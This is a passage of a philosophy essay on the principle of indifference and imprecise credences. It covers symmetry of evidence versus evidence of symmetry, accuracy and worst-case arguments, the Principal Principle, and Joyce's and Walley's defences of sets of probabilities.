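This is −41 when p is 0.3 and +39 when p is 0.7, and it takes every value in between. The ticket on A still has the higher expected value for some members, so the bonus does not settle the choice. With a sharp credence of 1/2, the difference is −1, so the bonus does settle it. For the ticket against A to have the higher expected value for every member, the bonus would have to exceed $40. With the vacuous set, it would have to exceed the $100 prize.

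The bonus detects equality in every member, which does not require sharp credences. Suppose you know that the odd faces of a die are alike and that the even faces are alike, but nothing about how odd faces compare with even ones. Each member gives the three odd faces together some probability x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Every odd face then gets x/3 and every even face gets (1 − x)/3, so the probability of each face ranges from 0 to 1/3 across the set, but faces 1 and 3 are equal in every member. Suppose you can choose between $100 on face 1 and $100 on face 3 plus a dollar. The option with the dollar has the higher expected value in every member. If face 2 replaces face 3, the expected value of the first option minus that of the second ranges from about −$34 to about +$32, so the dollar no longer settles the choice.

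The test works only if you compare options by whether the members agree. Many economists assume instead that people value an option by its lowest expectation. If the spread runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the tickets on A and against A are then both worth $30. The extra dollar raises the second to $31, which breaks the tie even though the two propositions are incomparable.

The conditions still differ under this rule, but in a different place. Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, consider a coin that different people toss in turn. You know little about how a person's tossing technique affects the result, and you have no reason to distinguish one person from another. You should then value a bet on heads followed by tails as much as a bet on tails followed by heads. But you might prefer half of each bet to the whole of either, since the two halves protect you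 against opposite errors.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads on each toss could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever the chance on the other tosses. The lowest probability of heads followed by tails is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, as is the lowest probability of tails followed by heads. A bet that pays $100 on either order alone is therefore worth $9. Half of each bet together pays $50 if the two tosses differ, which has a probability of at least 0.42, so the combination is worth $21.

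Now suppose instead that every member gives the two orders the same probability. Then half of each bet has the same expectation as the whole of either under every member, so combining them gains nothing. Epstein and Seo proved the general result that people who choose by lowest expectation are indifferent to the order of the tosses exactly when their representor, as a set, is symmetric with respect to order. Such people are indifferent to combining a bet with its reordered versions exactly when every member treats the order as irrelevant.

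### The unknown coin and the fair coin

The distinction between a symmetric state of opinion and an opinion about symmetry goes back to the statistician Peter Walley, who in 1991 distinguished "symmetry of evidence" from "evidence of symmetry". Your evidence is symmetric between heads and tails if it gives you no reason to distinguish them, so complete ignorance is enough. Evidence of symmetry is information that the coin, or the way someone tosses it, favours neither side.

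The most direct argument for keeping the two apart is in *Symmetry of Models Versus Models of Symmetry* (de Cooman and Miranda 2007), which compares two coins. You know nothing relevant about the first coin. It might be fair, heavily loaded, or even two-headed or two-tailed. You know that the second coin and the method of tossing it are completely symmetrical. For each coin, you can choose to bet one euro at even odds on heads or on tails.

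With the fair coin, you have a reason to regard the gambles as equally good, so you are indifferent between them. With the unknown coin, you have no reason to prefer either gamble but also no reason to judge them equally good, so on de Cooman and Miranda's account you are undecided.

A single probability function cannot represent that difference. Exchanging heads and tails does not change your evidence about the unknown coin, so it should not change your opinion. The only function that stays the same under this exchange gives 1/2 to each side. That is also the right function for the fair coin, so you have to be indifferent in both cases. A representor can have 1/2 as its only value for the fair coin and a wide symmetric set of values for the unknown one. With the vacuous set, the difference between the expected values of the two gambles on the unknown coin ranges from −2 to +2 euros, so a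 bonus of a few cents will not settle the choice.

De Cooman and Miranda blame this confusion for the trouble with Laplace's principle. They think he was right that ignorance calls for a symmetric state of opinion. But because he used only sharp probabilities, the only symmetric state available to him also expressed a belief that the cases were equally probable.

Defenders of sharp credences can partly answer this, because a single function can distinguish the coins if it covers their possible biases as well as the next toss. If you follow Laplace's rule of succession for the unknown coin, one head raises your credence in another from 1/2 to 2/3, but for the fair coin it stays at 1/2. The Encyclopedia describes this as a difference in how resilient the two credences are. But before the first toss, you are still indifferent between the two gambles on the unknown coin, so the answer will satisfy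 only those who think such indifference is a reasonable response to ignorance.

### Weak and strong invariance

De Cooman and Miranda turn Walley's distinction into two mathematical conditions. Let M be a representor, and let T be a way of rearranging the possibilities, such as exchanging heads and tails. For any probability function p, let Tp be the function that results from moving its values in the same way. If p gives heads 0.4 and tails 0.6, Tp gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.4. For the rearrangements that you have chosen to consider:

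- M is weakly invariant if, for every p in M and every T, Tp is in M.
- M is strongly invariant if, for every p in M and every T, Tp = p.

If the rearrangements include every permutation of the cells of a partition, a weakly invariant representor is a symmetric set, and every member of a strongly invariant representor gives the cells equal credence. The general definitions are useful because you may have evidence for some symmetries and not for others. For example, the representor for the die with similar odd faces and similar even faces is strongly invariant under rearrangements that keep odd faces odd and even faces even, but it is not even weakly invariant under a swap of faces 1 and 2 alone.

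Strong invariance implies weak invariance, because if p is in M and Tp = p, then Tp is in M. If M contains only p, the converse also holds, since Tp is in M only if Tp = p. In the terms of an earlier paper by Luis Pericchi and Walley, weak invariance describes a reasonable class of probability functions, whereas strong invariance describes a class of reasonable probability functions.

Weak invariance leaves much more open than strong invariance. With heads and tails, strong invariance permits only the sharp credence of 1/2, while weak invariance permits any interval centred on 1/2, from that single point to the whole range from 0 to 1. With a six-sided die, strong invariance under all permutations gives each face 1/6, while weak invariance requires all six faces to have the same lowest probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1/6. Weak invariance therefore does not by itself tell an ignorant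 person which set to adopt. De Cooman and Miranda favour the vacuous set, the only one that stays invariant when we also allow transformations that merge possibilities.

Strong invariance can also be impossible. In an infinite lottery with no evidence for any ticket, you might want every probability function in your set to stay the same however we renumber the tickets. De Cooman and Miranda prove that no probability function stays the same under every renumbering, using an argument much like Norton's about the same lottery. The vacuous set is still weakly invariant, because it contains all probability functions, and renumbering the tickets in any probability function gives another one.

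Goodsell and Nebel find a similar division in a puzzle about a sphere. A device at the centre fires a particle in a random direction. It seems that two regions of the surface must be equally likely to be hit if one is a rotation of the other, a principle they call Symmetry. But in 1947 the mathematician Raphael Robinson showed how to divide the surface into four extremely irregular pieces, A, B, C and D, so that B can be rotated to cover exactly B, C and D together, and C can be rotated to cover exactly A, B and C together. If B is as likely to be hit as B, C and D together, then we can remove B from both sides and conclude that hitting C or D is as likely as an impossible event. By the same reasoning, so is hitting A or B. The particle would then be as likely to hit the sphere as to do something impossible.

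Goodsell and Nebel's weaker principle, Invariance, requires only that rotating two regions together not change which of them is more likely. It allows a region and its rotated copy to be incomparable, as weak invariance does for two cells. They consider Invariance a better basis for imprecise probability than Symmetry, but they do not accept it. They show that it conflicts with everyday judgments, such as that the particle is likely to land on red if 999 of 1,000 equal segments are red. They prefer to keep every pair of regions comparable, and they doubt that either principle applies to regions as irregular as Robinson's. Their objection does not apply to a finite list of doors or die faces, where symmetric sets are easy to construct.

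If new information rules out some members of a strongly invariant set, the rest still form a strongly invariant set, because each member is symmetric by itself. A weakly invariant set can lose its symmetry this way. For example, dropping (0.6, 0.4) from the pair of functions for heads and tails leaves only (0.4, 0.6), which favours tails. This fits Walley's distinction, since knowing that a coin is fair is compatible with learning more about other things, but ignorance about a coin ends once you have evidence for one side.

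All this assumes that a representor describes an opinion that is itself unsettled. Some statisticians instead read it as a list of candidates for a single correct function that they have not yet identified. De Cooman and Miranda show that on this reading, the distinction between evidence of symmetry and symmetry of evidence disappears. In either case the correct function must be symmetric, so every asymmetric candidate is ruled out and the remaining set is strongly invariant. Ignorance about heads and tails then leads back to 1/2.

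## The case for the same probability

Defenders of the principle of indifference can admit that an unknown coin differs from a fair one and still give heads a credence of 1/2 in both cases. They argue that although you have less evidence about the unknown coin, your evidence still favours neither side. Critics agree that it favours neither side, but many deny that this requires a credence of 1/2.

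### Ordinary cases

White begins with cases in which equal credence seems plainly right. If a prize lies behind one of several doors, or a detective's evidence points equally at two suspects, it would be odd to think one door or suspect more likely than another. White argues that these judgments need not depend on a hidden belief about chances, such as the belief that someone picked the door at random. The example is a person who has lost track of the days and knows only that it is Monday or Tuesday. No chance process decided which day it is, yet a credence of 1/2 in each still seems right.

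A critic could reply that this person does have useful evidence, since there are as many Mondays as Tuesdays and people presumably lose track about as often on either. A more general weakness is that the cases count only against unequal sharp credences. We all find it odd to lean towards Monday without a reason, but a representor whose members give Monday and Tuesday (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) does not lean towards Monday either. It takes a further argument to show that the credence in each should be 1/2.

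### Why not 0.327?

White offers an evidentialist argument to explain the judgments. Suppose p and q form a partition and are evidentially symmetric, and you give p a credence of 0.327 and q 0.673. You are about twice as confident in q as in p. Only evidence could justify that, and by assumption your evidence supports q no more than p. The same objection applies to every other unequal split, which leaves only a credence of 1/2 in each.

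If symmetric evidence is a reason for equal confidence in two propositions, it is also a reason to give each a credence of 1/2, because two equal credences that add up to 1 must both be 1/2. Some philosophers deny that you need a reason to choose one credence over another, and think that evidence can leave you free to choose among several.

Kaplan rejected an earlier step. In his example, which Wilcox (2019) discusses at length in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Kaplan agreed that you have no reason to give black a higher value than white, but he thought this was because your evidence does not justify giving either colour a definite number. He therefore put every value from 0 to 1 into the representor. White's argument does not rule out this position, because it assumes that your opinion consists of some pair of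 numbers and eliminates the unequal pairs. White argues separately against spreads, using a game with a coin.

### From known frequencies to equal division

White also tries to derive the principle from a rule that many critics of the principle accept. Wilcox illustrates the rule with an example from Bacchus and colleagues. If you know that Eric has jaundice and that 80% of people with jaundice have hepatitis, and you know nothing else that bears on whether he has hepatitis, your credence that he does should be 0.8. In general, if you know that something is an F and that a proportion x of Fs are Gs, and you know nothing else relevant, your credence that it is a G should be x.

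White applies this rule to propositions. Take a marble from the urn whose proportions you do not know:

1. Let the Fs be the two propositions "the marble is black" and "the marble is white", and let the Gs be the true propositions.
2. The two propositions form a partition, so exactly one of them is true. You therefore know that the proportion of Fs that are Gs is 1/2.
3. "The marble is black" is one of the Fs, and you have no other evidence about whether it is true.
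4. By the frequency rule, your credence that the marble is black should be 1/2.

If there are n cells, one in n is true, and the same steps give each cell 1/n.

Levi had already objected to inferences of this kind. He thought that you can move from a frequency to a credence only if you know that the item was selected at random, so that every F had the same chance of being selected. Nobody randomly selected Eric from the people with jaundice, or "the marble is black" from a set of propositions. White and several other philosophers reject Levi's condition because it would forbid inferences that we routinely make and think reasonable. A doctor can use the figure for jaundice without knowing how the patient came to the clinic. Some fact about the selection could always change the doctor's credence, but that is true of almost any probability.

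Wilcox accepts White's conclusion but not this proof of it. Suppose you learn that nine of the ten balls in an urn are black. You also know that half of the propositions on the list "black, white" are true, but your credence in black should clearly be 9/10. Wilcox concludes that a proportion of concrete things should guide your credence in a way that a proportion of true propositions should not. White could reply that the frequency rule does not apply to the list here, because the count of the balls is further evidence about the colour. But then the proportion of truths on the list is equally further evidence about the ball, and White has to explain why the count always takes precedence. Someone who thinks that only concrete proportions should guide credence can accept the inference about Eric and reject the one about the marble.

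The proof does not show which list to use either. For the man who lives in France or the British Isles, the same steps give France a probability of 1/2 if you list two places and 1/3 if you list three, unless you have evidence that breaks the symmetry in one of the lists. White's defence is that we misjudge the symmetries in such cases.

### Longer lists

None of these arguments rules out Kaplan's very wide spreads, which Wilcox argues against. In Wilcox's example, every ball in the first urn is black or white, and every ball in the second has one of ten colours, including black and white. You know nothing about the proportions in either urn or how they were filled. Someone draws a ball from each. Wilcox thinks you should be less confident that the second ball is black than that the first one is, because there are more colours it could be. If you could win a million dollars by drawing a black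 ball, you would surely draw from the first urn.

Kaplan's view does not imply this judgment. With the vacuous set, your credences in "the first ball is black" and "the second ball is black" both range from 0 to 1, and the two propositions are incomparable, so you are not less confident in the second.

A defender could try leaving out the extreme values 0 and 1, and keep only members that make black less likely for the second ball than for the first. Wilcox shows that this does not help with the other colours. Some member gives the first ball a 0.1 probability of being black, and so gives the second ball less than 0.1. The other nine colours must then share more than 0.9, so at least one of them gets more than 0.1. That member makes the second ball more likely to be that colour than the first ball is to be black, which conflicts with Wilcox's intuition that each of the ten colours should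 get less confidence than either of the two.

The argument is a serious objection to the vacuous set, but a much weaker one to narrower sets. Suppose that each colour of the first ball has a spread from 0.4 to 0.6, and each colour of the second from 0.05 to 0.15. Every member of the set then makes each colour of the first ball more likely than any colour of the second, which is all the intuition requires. Wilcox thinks that removing irrelevant details such as colour and shape from the example leaves the principle of indifference, and that this principle explains the intuition well. A rule that required narrow symmetric spreads centred on 1/n would explain it too, but its defenders would have to say how wide the spreads should be.

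Kaplan could also say that anyone who accepts the intuition has already accepted something close to the principle of indifference. Wilcox replies that the example can still persuade undecided people, and reports having been one of them.

Wilcox defends the principle only for finite lists, and only when one way of dividing the possibilities is uniquely correct. He does not define "uniquely correct", but compares it to the word "chair", which we can apply without a definition. In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham denies that White's defence of indifference succeeds. Wilcox discusses Meacham's claim that rival divisions are available in every case, even for the three doors, and replies that a rival list makes no difference to you while you are unaware of it.

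### Accuracy and the worst case

In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew argued for equal credences by asking which credences best serve the goal of being close to the truth, rather than what the evidence supports. The ideal credence is 1 in every true proposition and 0 in every false one. The Brier score, one of several measures in Pettigrew (2022), *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, can be used to measure how far a person is from this ideal. It is the sum of the squared differences between the person's credence in each proposition and the ideal one, so a lower score is better.

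If your credences in heads and tails are both 0.5, your score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, your score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the coin lands heads, but 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it lands tails.

| Credences in heads and tails | Score if heads | Score if tails | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
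| 0.327 and 0.673 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

Pettigrew's rule is that before you have any evidence, you should choose the credences whose worst possible inaccuracy score is lowest. For heads and tails, that means 0.5 each.

The result holds for any finite number of cells. Let S be the sum of the squares of your credences in the n cells. If the true cell is one to which you gave credence c, your score is

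(1 − c)² + (S − c²) = 1 − 2c + S.

Your score is therefore worst when the cell with your lowest credence is true. That lowest credence is at most 1/n, and S is at least 1/n, so your worst score is at least 1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n. You reach this minimum only if all your credences are 1/n. The score here covers only the cells, but including propositions such as "door 1 or door 2" multiplies every score by the same number.

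The mathematics is beyond dispute, so the argument depends on the rule about worst scores. It is unclear why someone should care only about the worst case. A person with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 gives up a guaranteed score of 0.5 for the chance of a better one, 0.18, and in other cases we don't think it irrational to take some risk for a better result. *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017) objects that Pettigrew offers no argument for the rule and only suggests that the caution behind it is a "normative bedrock". Pettigrew's arguments for other requirements on credence do not use the rule. For example, the argument that credences should obey the rules of probability rejects credences only if some alternative is sure to be more accurate. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) explores how much depends on the choice of decision rule.

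The argument requires more caution as the number of cells grows. Suppose you judge credences by a weighted average of their best and worst scores, where lower scores are better. With two cells, equal credences come out best as long as the weight on the best score is at most 1/2, so you can be fairly adventurous and still end up with the principle of indifference. If the weight is 0.7, however, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 get an average of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, which is better than the 0.5 that equal credences get. With n cells the limit is 1/n, so with ten cells any weight above 1/10 makes some unequal division better.

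Even the worst-case rule gives equal credences only if errors about different cells are penalized equally. Suppose we double every penalty when the coin lands tails. The safest credence in heads is then about 0.41, because confidence in heads is penalized more heavily if the coin lands tails. A defender can say that nothing justifies treating the two errors differently, but that reply relies on the kind of symmetry that the argument was supposed to support.

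Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objected to the result. Someone who starts with equal credence in every complete description of the world cannot learn from experience, as the emerald example showed. Myrvold thinks learning from experience should be possible, and takes this as a reason to reject the worst-case rule.

Pettigrew has since given up the argument. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), he describes a six-year-old godson who knows the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election and almost nothing else about them. Pettigrew once argued that the boy should divide his credences equally over the finest list of possibilities he could formulate. He now allows many attitudes to risk, and therefore many starting credences.

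Another argument uses entropy, which measures how uninformative a probability function is. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ). With logarithms to base 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1, and 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of about 0.88. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 that we should adopt the function with the highest entropy that our evidence allows, because any other would build in information that we do not have. Without evidence, that function gives every cell the same probability. The rule also covers partial evidence: if you know only that the chance of door 1 is 1/2, it gives the other two doors 1/4 each. The rule is related to Pettigrew's argument, because the function with the highest entropy also has the lowest worst-case expected score if we measure inaccuracy by the negative logarithm of the credence in the true cell.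 But entropy depends on the list of cells, so this rule too gives France different credences on different lists.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, gives a practical version of the worst-case argument, in which equal credences minimise the worst expected loss from acting on them. The same mathematics can support the accuracy version, but Williamson thinks that version contradicts evidentialism, the view that what you should believe depends only on your evidence. White objected to 0.327 because the evidence does not support it, whereas on the accuracy argument the problem is the risk of a bad score, so a supporter of indifference cannot simply combine the two arguments. Pettigrew's and Williamson's versions also compare only single probability functions, so neither bears directly on whether your opinion should be a set of them.

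### Does the chance rule already imply indifference?

Many philosophers accept that credences should follow known chances but reject the principle of indifference. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, argue that accepting the first commits one to the second.

Their example has two medical-style tests, an a-test and an f-test, which can each come out positive or negative. You know that the chance of a positive a-test is 0.8, and you know nothing about the f-test or any link between the two. By the Principal Principle, your credence in a positive a-test should be 0.8, provided you have no evidence that overrides the chance, as the crystal ball did. Hawthorne and colleagues claim that learning that the f-test is positive would not override it, since you know of no connection between the tests. They claim the same about learning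 that the tests agree, meaning that both are positive or both negative. This does connect the tests, but you would still have no evidence about how the f-test came out.

These claims are enough to fix your credence in a positive f-test. Call it f. By the first claim, learning the result of the f-test leaves your credence in a positive a-test at 0.8, so you treat the two as independent. Your credence that both are positive is then 0.8f, and your credence that both are negative is 0.2(1 − f). If you learn that the tests agree, conditionalisation gives the a-test a new credence of

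0.8f / (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)).

By the second claim, this must equal 0.8. Multiplying out gives 0.16f = 0.16(1 − f), so f = 1/2. Replacing 0.8 with any other chance strictly between 0 and 1 also gives f = 1/2.

Hawthorne and colleagues restrict the result to simple propositions. Two unrelated simple propositions, B and C, can be true or false in four combinations, and giving each combination a credence of 1/2 would make the total 2 instead of 1.

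The second claim is the controversial one. If your credence in a positive f-test were 0.9, learning that the tests agree would raise your credence in a positive a-test from 0.8 to about 0.97, because agreement with a probably positive test is evidence that the a-test is positive too. If your credence in a positive f-test were 0.1, your credence in a positive a-test would fall to about 0.31. So learning that the tests agree keeps your credence in a positive a-test equal to the chance only if you already have a credence of 1/2 in a positive f-test, and a critic can say that the argument assumes its conclusion.

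Hawthorne and colleagues answer that whether information overrides a chance must depend on the information, not on your credences. Otherwise the Principal Principle would require you to follow the chance except when you don't. They add that without evidence about the f-test, a credence of 0.9 in it would be arbitrary, and that an arbitrary preference cannot turn neutral information into evidence. This second reply is close to White's evidentialist argument. If the complaint about 0.327 doesn't persuade you, it is hard to see why you should accept the claim about agreement.

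Gyenis and Wronski (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, show that the same conclusion follows without anything like the Principal Principle. The calculation suggests why, since it would work equally well if 0.8 were a hunch about the a-test, as long as neither piece of information changed the hunch.

*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (Pettigrew 2017) replies with Levi's version of the chance rule, which needs no separate clause about overriding evidence. If you know the whole chance function and learn E, your credence in a proposition should be its chance given E. Information is then harmless only if every possible chance function makes it independent of the proposition. Agreement between the tests fails this condition. If the tests are independent and the chance of a positive f-test is 0.9, the chance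 of a positive a-test, given agreement, is the same 0.97 as before. Pettigrew shows that this conditional chance can be anything from 0 to 1.

Pettigrew uses the example of a uranium sample that may decay within an hour to show that the conclusion fails as well as the argument. For someone without evidence, the chance of decay could be any number from 0 to 1. Any weighted average of the possible chance functions satisfies Levi's rule, and many of these averages give decay within the hour a credence other than 1/2.

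Levi's rule also has a surprising consequence. If you have no evidence at all, you cannot exclude chance functions that link tomorrow's weather in Addis Ababa to a coin toss in Quito. By Pettigrew's definition, rain in Addis Ababa is therefore not harmless information about the coin, even though the two seem unrelated. Hawthorne and colleagues had rejected a similarly strict definition by Meacham, under which the proposition that the sun will rise tomorrow would override the chance of rain this evening. Pettigrew accepts the consequence. You could assume that the possible positive and negative links cancel out, but requiring everyone to do so would assume the principle of indifference.

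Pettigrew is right that you can follow every known chance and still have a credence of 0.7 in an event whose chance you do not know. In *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, Gallow agrees that the argument of Hawthorne and colleagues fails, and credits Titelbaum and Hart, as well as Pettigrew, with finding its flaws. Gallow then goes much further and claims that the two principles are incompatible.

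### When equal credence conflicts with chance

The conflict concerns the stronger principle, which requires equal credence in every possibility you recognise when you have no evidence. It arises on the Humean view that chances summarise what actually happens. On the simplest version of this view, the chance that a coin lands heads is the proportion of its tosses that land heads. Anti-Humeans think chances are something over and above the results, so a fair coin could land heads every time, however unlikely that is.

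Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.9, and someone will toss it once. An anti-Humean recognises four possibilities, since each chance could go with heads or tails. Equal division gives each possibility a credence of 1/4. Your credence in heads, given that the chance is 0.9, is then 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2. Under the Principal Principle, it should be 0.9. Satisfying the principle requires giving "heads, with a chance of 0.9" nine times as much credence as "tails, with a chance of 0.9".

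*Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* proves that this happens whenever two possibilities share a chance function that makes one of them more likely than the other. Humeans can avoid some of these cases, but they have another problem with chance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains, Humean chances can assign a probability below 1 to the hypothesis that they are the chances. Lewis's rule then forces you to give that hypothesis no credence.

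One way out is to divide credence equally only over what happens, not over hypotheses about chance. If the coin's chance of heads could be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, you could give each hypothesis credence 1/3 and match your credence in heads to the chance under each. Your overall credence in heads would still be 1/2. Gallow finds no good motive for this exception. Pettigrew's and Williamson's arguments for equal division rest on caution, which applies to possibilities about chance as much as to any others. And if you may assume, before seeing any evidence, that chances are a good guide, it is unclear why you may not also assume that witnesses are, or that nature is uniform. If you divide credence equally over all possibilities, you can't treat even "John says that it is raining" as evidence of rain unless you have evidence that John is reliable.

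Gallow attributes a different solution to Williamson, on which you should have a credence of 0.9 in heads once you learn that the chance is 0.9, but your earlier credence in heads conditional on that chance need not be 0.9. This keeps equal division but gives up conditionalisation, which would take you from the four equal credences to a credence of 1/2 in heads.

The weaker principle of Keynes and White avoids the conflict because it applies only to propositions that are evidentially symmetric. White counts as evidence "whatever we have to go on", including reasons that do not come from experience. A chance of 0.9 is a reason to expect heads, so "heads, with a chance of 0.9" and "tails, with a chance of 0.9" are not evidentially symmetric. But the principle then depends on what other reasons there are, and if those reasons settled your credence in every possibility, it would add nothing.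 The arguments from caution cannot support this weaker version either, because dividing credence equally over all four possibilities is still more cautious.

Replacing the single credence function with a set of them does not remove the conflict. If every member follows the chances, every member gives "heads, with a 0.9 chance of heads" nine times the credence of "tails, with a 0.9 chance of heads". A symmetric set over the four possibilities would also need a member with those two credences swapped, and that member would not follow the chances. Joyce's principle requires a symmetric set, so it must be restricted, like White's, to cases where the evidence really is symmetric.

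## The case for the same set of probabilities

White's argument against a credence of 0.327 assumes that only evidence can justify leaning one way. Joyce argues similarly that evidence too thin to justify 0.327 may also be too thin to justify 0.5 or any other single number. He agrees with White that you should treat evidentially symmetric propositions alike, but denies that they must therefore get the same number, because a symmetric set of probabilities also treats them alike.

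In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern list Joyce, van Fraassen, Kaplan and Brian Weatherson among those who represent opinions by sets of probability functions. Walley built a related theory for statisticians.

### Three urns

Joyce's argument is easiest to see with three urns. Each holds ten marbles, which are black or white, and you are about to draw one marble at random from each urn.

- The known urn holds five black and five white marbles.
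- The lottery urn comes from a row of eleven urns, which hold 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 black marbles. Someone picked it from the row at random.
- The mystery urn could hold any mixture, and you know nothing about who filled it or how.

For the known urn, the chance of black is 1/2. For the lottery urn, each possible mixture had a chance of 1/11, and the average of 0, 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 1 is also 1/2. These two urns differ in what a draw would teach you. Suppose you draw a black marble and put it back. Your credence in black on the next draw stays at 1/2 for the known urn, but for the lottery urn it rises to

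(0² + 0.1² + … + 1²) / (0 + 0.1 + … + 1) = 3.85 / 5.5 = 0.7.

If you apply the principle of indifference to the mystery urn's eleven possible mixtures, each gets 1/11. You then have the same opinions about it as about the lottery urn, including the 0.7. But 1/11 is a known chance only for the lottery urn, since nobody held a lottery for the mystery urn. According to Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the core of Joyce's complaint is that adopting a precise credence in such a case is acting as if you had evidence that you lack. The complaint applies whether the number came from the principle of indifference or from a hunch.

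Joyce therefore blames the paradoxes on the way the principle turns very little information into an exact number. Joyce thinks this problem would remain even with a perfect method of choosing a partition.

Joyce thinks every member of your representor should give black a probability of 1/2 for the known urn and the lottery urn, but that the members should disagree about the mystery urn. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga argues against spreads but quotes their defenders at length. One passage describes spreads as "the proper response to unspecific evidence". In another, Levi explains that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary.

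An obvious objection is that nobody is so ignorant. You have seen many coins, and most coins are close to fair. Eva and Stern, whose example is a coin of unknown bias, suggest that anyone with this worry should imagine a Martian who has never seen a coin. That answers the objection but limits what the example can show about us. If only someone like a Martian could know nothing about a coin, most human opinions about coins should have fairly narrow spreads.

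### Balance and weight

The lottery urn and the mystery urn are alike in which way the evidence leans but differ in how much evidence there is, which Keynes called the weight of argument. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's term because "weight of evidence" has other uses. Lawyers, for instance, use it for the balance of the evidence about someone's guilt.

The weight of your evidence can grow while its balance stays the same. Suppose you know nothing about a coin and treat every possible bias, meaning every possible chance of heads, as equally likely. Your credence in heads is 1/2. You then toss the coin 1,000 times and get 500 heads. By the rule of succession, your credence in heads on the next toss is 501/1,002, which is still 1/2, even though you have learned a great deal about the coin. The philosopher Karl Popper presented cases like this as a paradox, and Peden responds with a measure of weight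 that uses imprecise probabilities. A range of probabilities that starts wide and narrows around 1/2 does change as the evidence comes in.

Defenders of sharp credences can point out that the tosses change a different credence. Your credence that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6 rises from 0.2 to almost 1. So a single probability function can reflect the weight of evidence too.

Joyce's side can ask where the 0.2 came from. A flat density over the bias gives you a credence of exactly 0.2 that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6, before you have seen any tosses. It also makes every number of heads in 100 tosses equally probable, so the probability of fewer than 34 heads is 34/101, or about 0.337. You should then be slightly more confident of getting fewer than 34 heads than of finding a prize behind the first of three doors, which has a probability of 1/3. It is hard to see how knowing nothing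 about a coin could support that comparison.

Treating heads and tails alike does not support it either. Here are three densities over the bias x, none of which changes if you exchange heads and tails:

| Density proportional to | Heads on the first toss | Bias between 0.4 and 0.6 | Heads again after one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√(x(1 − x)), which favours extreme biases | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 1 (the flat density) | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
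| x(1 − x), which favours middling biases | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

You could pick out the flat density by applying the principle of indifference to the bias, but then, as with the cubes, you would have to explain why the density should be flat over that quantity rather than another.

I think this is the best part of the case against sharp credences, but it proves less than Joyce wants.

If the representor contained only these three densities, every member would still give heads a probability of exactly 1/2. So doubts about exact opinions on the bias do not, by themselves, justify a spread of probabilities for heads. A spread also requires members that favour heads or tails, and Joyce has to explain why they belong in the representor.

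### The cube factory again

Joyce's principle of Symmetry requires your representor to be a symmetric set whenever you have no more reason to believe any cell of a partition than any other.

For a single coin, this allows lopsided members without demanding them. The principle becomes much more demanding when one proposition belongs to two partitions.

In the cube factory, applying indifference to both side length and area would require a single probability function to give "the side is at most 1 foot" both 1/2 and 1/4. The vacuous set avoids the contradiction because it contains one function that is uniform over length and another that is uniform over area.

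The vacuous set contains every probability function, so reshuffling never takes you outside it. Exchanging the probabilities of the two intervals of length in the member that is flat over area gives probability 3/4 to a side of at most 1 foot. Exchanging the probabilities of the smallest and largest bands of area in the member that is flat over length lowers the probability of the same proposition from 1/2 to about 0.13. Each interval of length and each band of area has a spread from 0 to 1, and so does each cell of van Fraassen's partition by volume.

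So with a set of probabilities, we can treat the propositions in every partition equally at once, which is impossible with one number. But this leaves us with almost no opinion about the cubes. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that such wide spreads conflict with plausible comparisons of confidence and can prevent learning.

### Should longer lists lower your confidence?

Walley reached the vacuous set by a different argument. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes two principles that Walley thought any state of ignorance should satisfy. Under the symmetry principle, if you have no reason to favour one outcome over another, your probabilities should be symmetric between them. Under the embedding principle, the probability you give to an event should not depend on the list of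 possibilities you place it in.

Equal division violates the embedding principle, since adding green to the list of colours lowered the credence that Keynes's book was red. Walley proved that only the vacuous set satisfies both principles.

Let L be the lowest value in the spread for red, and suppose your list has n colours. By symmetry, every colour on the list has the same lowest value, L. In each member of the set, the n values add up to 1 and none is below L, so L is at most 1/n. By the embedding principle, L stays the same however many colours you list, so L must be 0. If the list is just "red" and "not red", symmetry makes the lowest value for "not red" 0 as well, so the highest value for red is 1. The spread for red therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the same reasoning applies to any proposition that is neither certain nor impossible.

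Someone who follows White can object to the short list, since "not red" covers many colours and so may not be symmetric with "red". Without that step, the lowest value must still be 0, but the highest need not be 1.

The embedding principle also seems to clash with Wilcox's judgment that you should be less confident of drawing black from an urn with ten possible colours than from an urn with two. But in his example you know more about the two-colour urn, because you know that eight of the ten colours cannot come out of it. If you merely split "some other colour" into green, brown and the rest, you learn nothing about the book, and it would be odd for your confidence in red to fall.

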